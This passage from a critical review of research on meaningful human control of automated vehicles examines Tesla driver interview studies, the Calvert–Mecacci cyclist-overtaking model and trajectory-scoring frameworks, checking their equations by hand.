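This result is useful to designers because it identifies a reason that the system ignores. The trucks could compare the leader's route with each driver's planned route and warn of any difference. The study's own recommendations are more general, and include training modelled on that of airline pilots and fallback procedures other than an emergency stop.

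Invented cases can show that a failure is possible and who would be unable to prevent it, but nobody can check them against real events. The roadworks case is also slightly inconsistent, because the leading driver is steering at the start but then waits for the truck to steer itself. The takeover times are the study's strongest evidence because they were measured.

### Turning interviews into criteria

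The Delft researchers used interviews with Tesla owners to study what people experience in ordinary driving, which neither of the other methods draws on. The owners drove with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, both level 2 systems. FSD Beta, then in limited early access, could also make turns and change lanes off the highway.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) made a first attempt to analyse this material in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. They searched for passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want and how the driver felt about it. Their counts for the four tasks add up to 37 instances in which drivers felt unsafe, and the car had failed to track the drivers' reasons in all of them. Drivers felt safe in 54 instances, but the car had failed in 13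 of those too. For example, one driver sometimes had to brake manually because the car slowed too late for a stop sign, but had never felt unsafe.

Feeling unsafe therefore seems to be a more reliable sign of a tracking failure than feeling safe is of tracking success. However, the method partly produces this pattern, because the researchers inferred both the feeling and the failure from the same statement. Some of their judgements are also debatable. For example, one driver liked that the car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, but they classified this as a failure because human drivers often signal more briefly.

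The main study is *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025). It draws on 103 Zoom interviews, which lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers excluded the four in German to avoid translation errors and analysed the other 99.

For tracking, they considered two agents, the driver and the manufacturer, and only one kind of reason, the expectation of safety. They looked at four features: automatic emergency braking, collision warning, blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, which steers the car back towards its lane. They gave each relevant statement two marks. The first represented the manufacturer's expectations and recorded whether the feature, as the driver described it, behaved as Tesla said it should. They adapted this mark from an international standard called Safety of the Intended Functionality. The second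 represented the driver's expectations and recorded whether the driver expressed a sense of safety and trust.

The 2024 results cast doubt on that second mark. If drivers can feel safe while the car fails to track their reasons, a positive feeling is weak evidence of tracking. For example, the driver who had to brake for the stop sign would still get a plus.

Suryana and colleagues assessed tracing only for the driver, because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. They took their criteria from Tesla's instructions and matched them to parts of the tracing condition. Keeping hands on the wheel and staying alert counted as knowledge, readiness to correct the car counted as capability, and accepting responsibility for the car counted as moral awareness.

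The interviews included direct questions about most of these points, but not about tracking. To find statements about the four features, the researchers used a program that removed common words and then searched for pairs of words, such as "emergency" and "braking", within 20 words of each other. A language tool supplied related terms. The researchers then read and classified the passages. The word list affected what they could find. For example, the search for emergency braking would miss a complaint about phantom braking, in which the car brakes for no reason, unless the driver also used a word such as "emergency" or "urgent" nearby.

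### From a quotation to a verdict

One driver felt uneasy when passing parked vehicles because the car, while keeping its lane, "comes far too close to the vehicles on the right hand side". The passage matched the search terms for lane departure avoidance because the driver mentioned maintaining the lane. The statement received a plus for the manufacturer's expectations, since the car stayed in its lane as Tesla said it would, and a minus for the driver's expectations, since the driver called the experience very unsafe and stressful. The combined verdict was "partially tracked".

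Nobody measured the distance, so the car may have left plenty of room, and the driver may have been nervous or misremembered. Suryana and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend combining drivers' reports with data recorded by the car. They also acknowledge that the interviews were not designed to assess meaningful human control. Nordhoff had collected them to study why drivers and automation disengage, and the interviewers never introduced the concept. The analysis included no check on whether a second person would have classified the statements the same way.

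These limits seriously restrict what can be learned from the study about the car's behaviour. But tracking is a relation between behaviour and reasons, and the car's data would supply only the behaviour. A log could record the clearance to each parked vehicle without showing that the driver wanted more. The driver's report is fairly direct evidence of that. Tracing depends even more on asking people. In the 2026 thesis, which includes a driving simulator study as well as the interviews, Suryana concludes that recorded behaviour can capture aspects of tracking but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

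Interviews can also reveal problems that nobody thought to model. One driver's display kept rebooting about every three seconds and set off a loud collision warning each time, although nothing was in the way. Another driver's car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight through it. A third driver reported that bright sunlight from the side blinded a camera. A designer simulating collision warnings would probably vary the speed and distance of the car ahead, but might never include a rebooting display.

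This defence applies more to failures than to reasons. Suryana and colleagues fixed safety as the only expectation in advance, so they could not find others, such as comfort or saving time, in the 2025 analysis. The 2024 study was more open. Some of its drivers felt unsafe because the car did not accelerate with the flow of traffic, especially when joining a highway, and so identified fitting in with other drivers as a reason that the car should track.

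### Which features drivers could rely on

Lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring did best. In more than 80% of the statements about each, the feature worked as Tesla described and the driver felt positive about it. Drivers said lane keeping made long trips less tiring and let them look further ahead. A driver with no peripheral vision on the right side valued the blind spot display, and others liked comparing what the car had detected with what they could see. The display may also help with tracing, because it shows drivers what the system misses.

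Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Several drivers credited them with preventing a crash, while others described phantom braking, missed debris on the highway, or warnings about cars still far away. No driver reported a positive impression of a feature that had failed to work as intended.

The study sorts its findings into 14 situations. The car tracked both the driver's and the manufacturer's expectations in five, only the manufacturer's in three, and neither in six. Each situation counts once, however common it is, so these figures do not measure how often the car failed. The sunlight and parked-vehicle problems were each reported by one driver.

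The mark for the manufacturer's expectations is also less objective than it looks. Tesla's manual warns that weather can interfere with the system, so a camera blinded by the sun arguably behaves as described, but Suryana and colleagues counted it as a departure from Tesla's description. If they had followed the warning, they would have marked the event "partially tracked" rather than "not tracked".

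The findings also do not always indicate which way to change the design. Suryana and colleagues suggest that emergency braking could engage earlier, because drivers prefer the car to act early. Yet one driver they interviewed complained that the car braked hard for a turning vehicle about 200 metres ahead, and worried about being hit from behind. Earlier braking might therefore reassure some drivers and alarm others. An engineer would need to know how the effect varies with distance and speed, which they cannot learn from the interviews.

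### Better automation, worse supervision

The tracing results show how differently drivers supervised the two systems. The table gives the number of drivers who mentioned each theme. A driver could mention several themes, and the researchers excluded those that fewer than five drivers mentioned.

| Criterion | What drivers described | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
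| | One hand | 13 |
| | Varies between Autopilot and FSD Beta | 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Attention on highways, often reduced | 7 |
| | Varies between Autopilot and FSD Beta | 26 |
| Ready to correct the car | Through the steering wheel | 19 |
| | Through the pedals | 10 |
| | Varies between Autopilot and FSD Beta | 28 |
| Moral awareness | Accepts control and responsibility | 19 |

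Drivers most often said that both their alertness and their readiness to take over depended on which system they were using. They generally watched FSD Beta closely because they expected it to make mistakes. They relaxed with Autopilot, especially on familiar highways, because it had rarely failed. One driver described being "hyper aware" with FSD Beta and not so ready to take over with Autopilot.

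The two conditions can therefore work against each other at level 2. As the car gets better at keeping its lane, the driver becomes less ready for when it fails to. In a proposition accompanying the thesis, Suryana goes further and claims that human operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews show that perceived danger and vigilance go together, but they do not rule out other ways to sustain a feeling of responsibility. They also suggest that vigilance and a feeling of responsibility do not always occur together. Several drivers said that a crash would be their fault, while others, who knew the rules well, rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it just enough to silence the car's reminders.

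The researchers asked drivers whether they typically kept their "hands" on the wheel, so some of the 39 recorded as using both hands may simply have answered yes. Nineteen drivers expressly accepted responsibility, but the other 80 did not necessarily reject it. The published list of questions omits the one about responsibility, which the researchers identified from interviews in which drivers read it aloud.

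The sample probably makes the drivers look better than average. The researchers recruited them through online Tesla groups and personal referrals, and Tesla had chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. People also tend to present themselves well in interviews, so these drivers' admissions that they do not always pay attention are more convincing than claims of constant vigilance would be.

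Suryana and colleagues conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. The evidence supports this for tracking, since even a few credible failures rule out full compliance, but it is incomplete for tracing. The tracing criteria mostly measure whether drivers follow Tesla's instructions rather than whether they understand what the car can do. More importantly, tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the system's design or use, and an engineer or manager at Tesla might have met the condition. By interviewing only drivers, the researchers accepted Tesla's own allocation of responsibility, which is the kind of disclaimer that the crash paper had criticised.

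## Control as a quantity to maximise: the cyclist-overtaking model

To reassure the Tesla driver who felt unsafe beside parked vehicles, an engineer has to decide how much more room the car should leave and whether slowing down would help as much. In 2020, Calvert and Mecacci tried to make such questions answerable by expressing meaningful human control as a single number that depends on distance, speed, time and experience. They then simulated a car that adjusts its driving to raise that number as it learns to overtake a cyclist.

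Its developers describe the cyclist-overtaking model as a first attempt to quantify meaningful human control for road traffic. The model gives a good idea of what equations can offer a designer and how much someone has to assume before calculating anything.

### From two conditions to six variables

Calvert and Mecacci began by listing the parts of the traffic system. Infrastructure includes the road layout and traffic signals. The vehicle has sensors, pedals, a steering wheel and an automated driving system. The driver has a state of mind, such as stress or distraction, as well as perceptions, goals and moral understanding. The list also includes the environment, but the model assumes ordinary weather with no effect on traffic.

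They then broke each condition into branches. For tracking, one branch covers the agents whose reasons may count, from the driver to society. Another covers the reasons themselves, from a driver's wishes, such as taking the next exit, to traffic regulations and the moral norms behind them.

Tracing has two parts. The first is knowledge and capacity, and the second is moral awareness. People gain knowledge from formal training such as driving lessons, informal sources such as the car's manual, and experience. Capacity depends on the task, which can range from planning a route to making small steering corrections without thinking. Moral awareness requires the person in control to know the generally accepted values and accept moral and legal responsibility for what the vehicle does.

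Calvert and Mecacci left most of this out of the equations. They excluded norms, values, moral standards and the law because they found them too complex to express in operational terms. They thought that studying society's values alone would take extensive research and still capture only a small part of the real picture. They also feared that further branching would lead to unproven theories and tangled cross-connections.

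The six remaining variables are the car's gap to the cyclist, its gap to the centre line, its speed, the time it takes to pass, the number of cyclists it has met, and the number of those encounters that went badly. These are sensible choices for a first model, since a computer can measure or count all of them. But they exclude the whole distal end of the proximity scale. For instance, the model omits a regulator's rule on passing distance, although one of the theory's most distinctive claims is that a regulator can be among a car's controllers.

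### The equations

The control score is a sum without a unit:

control = tracking + tracing

Tracking is itself the sum of two reasons:

tracking = safety reason + travel-time reason

The safety reason represents a general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. The travel-time reason represents the driver's wish to finish the journey quickly. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the car already satisfies the operational reasons, which concern how it carries out the manoeuvre, and leave them out.

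The safety reason depends on how much room the car leaves and how fast it goes:

safety reason = [log(a₁ × gap to cyclist ÷ speed) + log(a₂ × gap to centre line ÷ speed)] ÷ b

The sensitivity parameters a₁, a₂ and b are 1, 1 and 5. The model replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Because of the logarithm, widening a gap from 20 to 40 cm adds as much as widening it from 40 to 80 cm. Calvert and Mecacci chose this shape because the danger of driving very close to something can be severe but eases quickly with distance.

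The travel-time reason has a part for time and a part for speed:

travel-time reason = c₁ ÷ (c-th root of T) + (1 − c₁) × (v₀ − |v − v₀|) ÷ v₀

Here T is the time it takes to pass the cyclist, including the wait behind them, v is the car's speed, and v₀ is the speed the driver wants. With c = 3, the root is a cube root, and with c₁ = 0.8, the time term gets most of the weight. The result measures how well the car satisfies the driver's wish, and it starts high and falls as the car waits.

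Tracing is a product:

tracing = knowledge × capacity

Calvert and Mecacci multiply here because neither factor is any use without the other. A driver who cannot move gains nothing from knowing how to drive. The two factors have their own equations:

knowledge = d₁ + (1 − d₁) × (1 − 1/kʰ)

capacity = d₂ + (1 − d₂) × min(1 − q × bad encounters ÷ k, 1)

The number of encounters so far is k. The starting level of knowledge, d₁, is 0.4, and h determines how quickly knowledge grows. For capacity, d₂ is 0.5 and q, the influence of bad encounters, is 2, which simplifies the formula to 1 minus the share of encounters that went badly. A car with one bad encounter in five has a capacity of 0.8.

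Two further rules turn these quantities into behaviour. The car overtakes when

2 × knowledge × capacity × safety reason > travel-time reason

The 2 balances the two sides of the rule and has no physical meaning. A shorter version of the rule in the same paper omits it. A low value for the travel-time reason means that the driver's wish to make progress is going unmet, so the car is more likely to pull out when that value is low. The longer the car waits, the less safety it needs before it pulls out.

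Until then, the car keeps adjusting its planned gap and speed:

choose the gap and speed that maximise tracking(gap + 0.01 m × bad encounters so far, speed)

The extra centimetre for each bad encounter is meant to widen later gaps. Tracing changes only from one encounter to the next, so it does not appear in this rule, and the car maximises tracking alone within an encounter.

A designer can use equations like these to calculate how much change in one variable has the same effect as a given change in another. Gap and speed enter the safety reason only as a ratio, so widening both gaps from 50 to 60 cm improves it as much as slowing from 12 to 10 metres per second. Someone using the evaluation cascade or a set of interviews might conclude that both changes would help, but couldn't establish that they help equally. Santoni de Sio and colleagues had this kind of fine-tuning in mind.

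A model also makes the counterfactual test for tracking easy to run. An engineer can change one parameter and rerun the simulation to see whether a car would behave differently if the driver were in less of a hurry.

### Two hundred encounters with a weaving cyclist

Calvert and Mecacci ran the model in MATLAB. The simulated car, a level 4 vehicle on a two-way urban road, meets a cyclist 200 times. Each encounter lasts up to 600 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the car has a minute to overtake. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h), and the car's desired speed is 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h).

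The lane is 1.2 metres wide in the model, because Calvert and Mecacci subtracted the widths of the car and the cyclist and treated both as points. All 1.2 metres are therefore clear space. The cyclist's default position is half a metre from the kerb, with a sideways movement of

m₁ × sin(−t/5) + m₂ × a random number between 0 and 1

where t is time, m₁ is 0.6 and m₂ is apparently 0.2, since the paper prints the name m₁ for both values. At one extreme, this would put the cyclist up to 10 cm beyond the kerb.

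To overtake, the car must cover 12 metres more than the cyclist: 5 for the following distance, 5 for the length of the vehicle and 2 as a buffer. The car travels 8 metres per second faster than the cyclist, so this takes 1.5 seconds. Once the car has pulled out, it always completes the pass. If the cyclist weaves into its path and the distance between them falls to zero, the model records a bad encounter. On a real road this would be a collision unless the car reacted. Any other pass counts as good, even if the car misses the cyclist by a centimetre.

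As the car gained experience, bad encounters became less frequent, the car passed sooner and the control score rose. Calvert and Mecacci attribute the higher score to improvements in safety, in travel time and in knowledge and capacity together. (They write at one point in their discussion that travel time increased, but their results describe a shorter time, and a longer one would have lowered the score.) Nearly all the adjustment was in distance, and the chosen speed stayed close to the desired 12 metres per second.

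The rule against reconsidering is hard to reconcile with the theory that the model is supposed to express. A cyclist's sudden swerve is the kind of morally relevant change that a car must detect to satisfy the tracking condition, but this car cannot respond to any reason for a second and a half. A bad encounter is therefore a failure of tracking, but in the equations it lowers capacity, which belongs to tracing. An assessor who saw a low tracing score might look for an ill-informed person when the problem was that the car could not abandon a manoeuvre.

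### One decision by hand

In the car's first encounter, its knowledge is 0.4. Its capacity is 1 because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose the cyclist has drifted to the kerb and the car plans to pass at 12 metres per second with 0.6 metres on either side. The midpoint is the best position under the safety formula, which treats the two gaps alike.

With the gaps in metres, each gap divided by the speed is 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Adding two of these logarithms and dividing by 5 gives −1.2, which the model replaces with 0. The left side of the decision rule is then 0, while the travel-time reason stays above 0, so the car never overtakes. More experience doesn't change this, because the experience term is multiplied by 0.

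Slowing down would not help the car either, because the safety reason is positive only at speeds below 0.6 metres per second, and the cyclist is travelling at 4. The result does not depend on exactly how the formula groups its terms, because two gaps that add up to 1.2 metres have a product of at most 0.36, and the logarithm of that is negative even before speed is included.

Yet Calvert and Mecacci report that the car overtakes repeatedly, so they must have produced their results with a different formula or different units from those they published.

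Centimetres work better. Each gap is now 60, the ratio to speed is 5, and the safety reason comes to 0.64. The left side of the decision rule is 2 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.64, or about 0.52, so the car waits until the travel-time reason falls below that. Driving at the desired speed contributes a constant 0.2. The time part must therefore drop to about 0.32:

0.8 ÷ (cube root of T) = 0.315, so T ≈ 16 seconds

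If the cyclist is at the kerb at that moment, the car pulls out. This is believable behaviour for a cautious beginner with a minute to spare. The simulation may well have used centimetres.

But using centimetres does not reproduce the finding about speed. If this car passed at 6 metres per second instead of 12, its safety reason would rise by 0.28. The speed part of the travel-time reason would fall by 0.1, and the longer pass would subtract a few hundredths more. Slowing down gives the higher tracking score, so a car that maximises tracking should have slowed down, but the simulated car did not. With metres, the safety reason stays at 0 and slowing down would not raise the score, but the car never overtakes, so neither unit reproduces both reported results.

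The paper also seems to give no value for h, which controls how fast knowledge grows and is needed to redraw the learning curve. By the tenth encounter, knowledge rises from 0.4 to 0.94 if h is 1, but only to 0.52 if h is 0.1.

These faults affect the published results more than the idea. A reader can find them with a pocket calculator, which is an advantage of using equations. A mistaken rating of 4 for an engineer's moral awareness would be much harder to catch. However, a computer-generated curve looks more like a measurement than a rating does, so readers may be less inclined to check it.

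### What the car gains from experience

The table extends the hand calculation to show how the score depends on the car's knowledge. The other inputs stay fixed at 60 cm on either side, 12 metres per second and no bad encounters.

| Knowledge | Passing time at which the car pulls out | Control score at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 seconds | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 6 seconds | 1.79 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 seconds | 2.25 |

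The score rises by 0.69 from the top row to the bottom row. Knowledge accounts for 0.3 of that and the shorter wait for the rest. The safety reason contributes nothing, because the car passes the cyclist at the same distance and speed in all three rows. The control score can therefore rise without any improvement for the cyclist. If h is 1, the car reaches the bottom row on its second encounter, so one uneventful encounter would cut its wait from 16 seconds to 1.5.

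Experience can reduce the space a car leaves the cyclist. Sixteen seconds into an encounter, the beginner car overtakes only if there is at least 60 cm on either side. A car with knowledge close to 1 and the same clean record would overtake with about 23 cm.

This would be defensible if the car's knowledge were a skill, since skilled drivers sometimes manage safely with smaller margins. But in the model, knowledge is a count of encounters, and it rises even after a collision. The car cannot predict the cyclist's weaving any better at the 200th encounter than at the first, and it still commits to overtaking without knowing how the cyclist will move.

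Part of the rise in the score is therefore built into the model. Knowledge depends only on the number of encounters and the fixed parameters, so it would climb towards 1 even if the car never changed how it drove. With a clean record, this alone would add as much as 0.6 to the score.

The car does learn through the other two channels. Bad encounters lower its capacity, which makes it more selective, and each one adds a centimetre to the gap it plans to leave. The fall in bad encounters is better evidence of learning than the score is, because the equations do not guarantee that fall.

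Even this learning is one-sided, because the model records bad encounters only with the cyclist. The extra centimetres move the car away from the cyclist and towards the oncoming lane. After 20 bad encounters, the shift would be 20 cm, in a lane that leaves only 70 cm when the cyclist is in the default position. The safety reason falls as the gap to the centre line shrinks, but the car cannot learn from this that it has moved too far.

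### Whose knowledge the tracing term measures

Tracing is supposed to identify a human being who understands the system and can fairly answer for it, but the model measures how often a vehicle has encountered a cyclist. Calvert and Mecacci refer to the knowledge and capacity of the "vehicle/driver", a term that doesn't distinguish the person from the car. They seem to have a person in mind when they argue for multiplying knowledge by capacity, because their argument concerns a driver who cannot move. However, the simulated car is at level 4, where there may be no driver, and the equation uses the car's experience.

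When one of a company's cars passes its 150th cyclist, the designer understands the system better only if somebody studies the records. The designer may even understand it less, as Andreas Matthias feared would happen with machines that learn. If a car changes its passing distance and its readiness to overtake after every encounter, it moves steadily away from the version its engineers tested, yet the tracing term would keep rising.

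Calvert and Mecacci also assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their moral role, so they leave that part of the condition out of the model. They state this openly, and it is acceptable for a demonstration. But the crash analysis, which they had earlier written with colleagues, found that manufacturers fell short on moral awareness.

Awareness could easily be added back as a third factor alongside knowledge and capacity. With awareness at 0.4, even a car with perfect knowledge and capacity would have a tracing score of 0.4. But no sensor measures awareness, so someone would have to supply that number. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that quantifying such things may require arbitrary choices or psychometric methods, such as psychologists' questionnaires and scales. They suggest the more modest aim of establishing whether one person is more aware than another, other things being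 equal.

A rating like those in the cascade would be an obvious source. The mathematical formulation would then need the results of a descriptive evaluation as an input rather than replace that evaluation, and any flaws in those results would carry over into it.

The quantity labelled "tracing" in the model is closer to a vehicle's operating competence. This is useful to a manufacturer, and a car with a poor record should overtake less readily, but it does not help decide who should answer for a collision.

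The tracking half is closer to the theory because both of its reasons belong to people and the car's behaviour varies with them. These reasons conflict when a driver is stuck behind a bicycle on a narrow street. The model includes the cyclist's point of view only through the general wish not to make others feel unsafe, whereas later methods for scoring a car's planned path separate the reasons by person.

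### Arbitrary values and a missing comparison

Calvert and Mecacci call their parameter values arbitrary but logical, and explain that they began with plausible assumptions and adjusted them until the model was stable. They say the same of their decision to add tracking to tracing with equal weights, and they know of no evidence for or against it. That decision is part of a wider dispute about measuring control on a scale. They invite other researchers to replace their formulas with better-founded ones.

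They answer most objections by saying that the case is meant to demonstrate a mechanism, not to predict how many cyclists an automated car would endanger, and they warn against over-analysing the absolute values. They also believe that control has no theoretical maximum and that a score makes most sense when compared with an earlier score for the same system.

This is a fair answer to anyone who asks what a safety reason of 0.64 means, since the number has no meaning by itself. The answer is less convincing where an arbitrary value determines what the car does. One such value is the weight c₁, which divides the travel-time reason between time and speed. In the hand calculation, the published weight of 0.8 makes the beginner wait 16 seconds. A weight of 0.9 shortens the wait to 10 seconds, and 0.7 lengthens it to 35. At 0.6, the wait would be well over two minutes, so the car would not overtake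 within the simulation's one-minute limit. An engineer could reasonably have picked any of the four weights. Calvert and Mecacci mention trying other parameter values only in connection with speed.

This sensitivity to small changes in a weight also makes fine-tuning possible. But to tune the model well, a designer needs some evidence about which weight is right, such as how long drivers will put up with waiting behind a bicycle. The model shows where such evidence would go but does not contain any.

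Calvert and Mecacci did not compare their method with another. They cite earlier work on value-sensitive design (building human values into technology) that concluded that important ethical risks may be impossible to quantify or observe. They infer that testing their approach against a benchmark would not be valid. This is an odd reason in a paper whose purpose is to quantify an ethical idea. It might excuse them from comparing their control score with another measure of risk, but not from comparing their car with a simpler one.

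The study could have compared its car with several simpler ones. One could have had its knowledge fixed at 0.4. Another could have ignored the control score, waited for a set gap before overtaking, and widened that gap by a centimetre after each collision. If this second car had hit no more cyclists than the study's car, meaningful human control would have contributed little to the fall in bad encounters. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the tracking and tracing equations produced the improvement or whether adding the centimetre would have been enough.

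The claims made for the model are therefore somewhat too strong. The paper's abstract says that the demonstration shows the validity of the approach. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who include both of the model's creators, later described the feasibility of applying meaningful human control to evaluation and design as proven. If feasibility means that versions of the two conditions can be written as functions that a simulated car acts on, the 2020 model supports this, but it does not show that a higher score means more human control.

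Suryana's doctoral thesis, which Calvert co-supervised, is less positive about the 2020 paper. It groups the paper with work that remains primarily conceptual, and adds that current approaches often stop short of models ready for simulation. That is slightly harsh, since the 2020 model ran through 200 encounters in MATLAB. But other researchers could not repeat the run from the published equations without guessing the units and inventing a value for h.

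## Scoring planned trajectories and model decisions against human reasons

The 2020 cyclist-overtaking model left out traffic law and had no separate score for the cyclist. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scored a simulated car separately for a policymaker, a cyclist and a driver, and used the scores to decide when the car should reconsider its plan. The same Delft group later ranked alternative paths with similar scores. In 2026 it tested whether an AI model's driving decisions respond to human reasons written into its instructions.

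All three methods concern tracking. None of them looks for a person who understands the car and could answer for what it does.

### When a car should reconsider its plan

In the simulated car, a planner draws a path to the destination and a controller steers along it. Suryana and colleagues added a supervision layer that recalculates three scores at every time step. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 until the car crosses a limit. After that, the formulas are:

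policymaker's score = e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line)

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 10 spent within 12 m of the cyclist)

cyclist's score = e^(−0.2 × metres short of 8) × e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 5 spent within 8 m)

Past a limit, each extra metre or second cuts the score by about 18%. The researchers chose this curve because people's sense of risk changes quickly once a situation crosses a threshold. They based the limits on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave. If any of the three scores falls below 0.7, the planner generates a new path.

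The paper prints the cyclist's distance term with its sign reversed, which would give a car one metre away a score of about 4 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The formula above uses the corrected version from the group's next paper. Suryana's dissertation contains the reversed version in one chapter and the corrected one in the next.

The test took place on a narrow two-way road where the rules forbid using the left lane. Without supervision, the car followed a slow cyclist in a stop-and-go pattern and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. By then the driver's score had dropped almost to zero. With supervision, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the left lane, overtook, moved back and reached the goal in 18 seconds. (By the published formula, the driver's score needs 11.8 seconds to fall to 0.7, so the reported time is slightly early.)

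The driver's score depends only on time spent near the cyclist, so a simple timer could have triggered the same manoeuvre. Separate scores would be more useful if the cyclist's or the policymaker's reason went unmet first, but the study simulated no such case. The scores do give an engineer a readable explanation of why the car changed its plan, which Suryana and colleagues count among the framework's main benefits.

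The supervision layer also does not choose the new path. Normally the planner gives a forbidden lane a high penalty, much as it does an obstacle. When a score falls too low, the planner can temporarily reduce that penalty and search the forbidden lane as well. This helps an impatient driver, but would be the wrong response if the policymaker's score had fallen because the car was already over the line. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not settle conflicts between people's reasons, and leave the choice among alternatives to future work.

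### One threshold, three standards

Under these formulas, using a threshold of 0.7 for everyone is strict for some people and lax for others. The policymaker's score falls to 0.7 only when the car is 1.78 metres over the centre line. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line, where the score is still 0.705. A car could therefore drive down the middle of the oncoming lane indefinitely without the policymaker's score triggering a new plan.

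The cyclist's score, by contrast, falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres. A car passing a cyclist on an ordinary two-lane road always comes closer than that, yet the paper's formal problem statement requires every score to stay above its threshold. Eight metres may be a sensible limit for a car following a cyclist, but the formula also applies it to a car alongside.

Suryana and colleagues discuss a different difficulty with thresholds, which is how high to set them. A low threshold leaves people's reasons unmet for longer, while a high one makes the car replan too often and use more computing power. They suggest learning threshold values from human data, but concede that a threshold cannot capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or visibility on a hilly road.

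### Ranking the alternatives

Once the car has reason to reconsider, something has to compare the available paths. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* supplies a rule for this:

score of a path = balance × sum of (each person's weight × that person's average score along the path)

The weights add up to 1. One person can have several reasons, each with its own weight, but in the study each person has a single reason. The policymaker cares about staying in lane, the driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. The method calculates their scores with the same formulas as before and averages them over all the time steps in the path.

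The scenario comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines while a human driver overtook illegally. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

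The table shows a comparison of this kind, calculated by hand from invented paths and the supervision framework's limits. The car has already spent 12 seconds within 8 metres of the cyclist, and each path covers the next 10 seconds. An overtaking car spends 4 seconds at a fixed distance from the cyclist and is then clear. A car that stays behind follows at 7 metres.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Score with equal weights |
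|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap: 1 m from cyclist, 0.5 m over the line | 0.962 | 0.785 | 0.617 | 0.788 |
| Medium gap: 2 m from cyclist, 1.5 m over the line | 0.896 | 0.785 | 0.620 | 0.767 |
| Large gap: 3 m from cyclist, 2.5 m over the line | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.751 |
| Stay behind | 1.000 | 0.290 | 0.087 | 0.459 |

The best and worst paths match the published result. The closest pass scores highest because two extra metres of room raise the cyclist's score by only 0.008, while the extra distance over the line lowers the policymaker's by 0.119.

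The 8-metre limit is part of the cause, because it makes one metre and three metres both look very close. The rest of the cause is that the cyclist's distance term is multiplied by the comfort term. After 12 seconds of close following, comfort has fallen to about 0.25, which shrinks the effect of everything else the cyclist cares about. Without the comfort term, the two extra metres would be worth about six times as much. So the longer a car has followed a cyclist, the less its score depends on how closely it passes.

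An equal-weight score that ranks the tightest pass highest is hard to reconcile with what experts on automated vehicles told Suryana in interviews for the dissertation. They consistently treated safety as the main concern and rarely let efficiency or comfort override it. They saw the traffic rule as a conditional obligation that other goals could override. The score allows the rule to be broken, which they would accept, but it does little to protect the cyclist.

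### What the weights can change

The researchers varied the weights and recorded which path ranked first. Giving the driver strong priority favoured the small gap, prioritising the cyclist favoured the large gap, and prioritising the policymaker favoured staying behind. Near the boundaries between these weight ranges, a small adjustment switched the preferred path.

In the worked example, those boundaries are far from equal weights. The large gap scores highest only if the cyclist's weight is more than 14 times the policymaker's. Staying behind scores highest only if the policymaker has about 93% of the weight, with the other two sharing the rest. This is largely because the method averages over time, so four seconds on the wrong side of the road lowered the small-gap path's score by only 0.038 over a ten-second window. A longer window would reduce that penalty further, and would also reduce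 the penalty for a brief near miss. The dissertation's version of the method lets an engineer replace the average with another way of combining the time steps.

The shape of the formulas explains why the study reports no region in which the medium gap alone scores highest. Each further metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score by less than the metre before, and each further metre of room raises the cyclist's score by more. So if moving halfway out improves the overall score, moving all the way out improves it further. Among passes that take the same time, the closest or the widest one available always scores highest, whatever the weights. A human driver who wanted to respect both the cyclist and the solid line might well choose a gap in between.

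The balance term is there to stop a designer from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when somebody's weight is 0:

balance = (1 − typical deviation from equal weights ÷ 0.577) × (smallest weight ÷ equal share)

The typical deviation is a root mean square, and 0.577 is a constant for three people. With 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for each of the others, the deviation is 0.189 and the result is (1 − 0.189/0.577) × 0.6, or 0.40. The paper gives 0.487, which is the result without dividing the deviation by 0.577.

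A bigger problem than the slip is that the balance term depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change their order. If a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 0.01, all the scores would shrink, but the car would choose the same path as it would without the balance term. Only a weight of exactly 0 has an effect, because every path then scores 0 and none is preferred. Someone comparing sets of weights can use the term to spot a lopsided set, but it does not protect the cyclist once the designer has chosen the weights.

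The researchers suggest the method could help in approving vehicles. A regulator could check whether a car's planned behaviour fits stated priorities without seeing the manufacturer's source code, or infer which weights might have produced a chosen path. That inference may reveal little, though. In the worked example, the small gap scores best under such a wide range of weights that seeing a car choose it would rule out few of them.

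They acknowledge that the method does not determine which weights are ethically right, and that it treats compliance as a matter of degree, while a police officer might consider a solid line either crossed or not. The simulation involved one car and one cyclist, and nobody asked real cyclists or drivers whether the scores matched their judgement.

### Testing a model as a closed box

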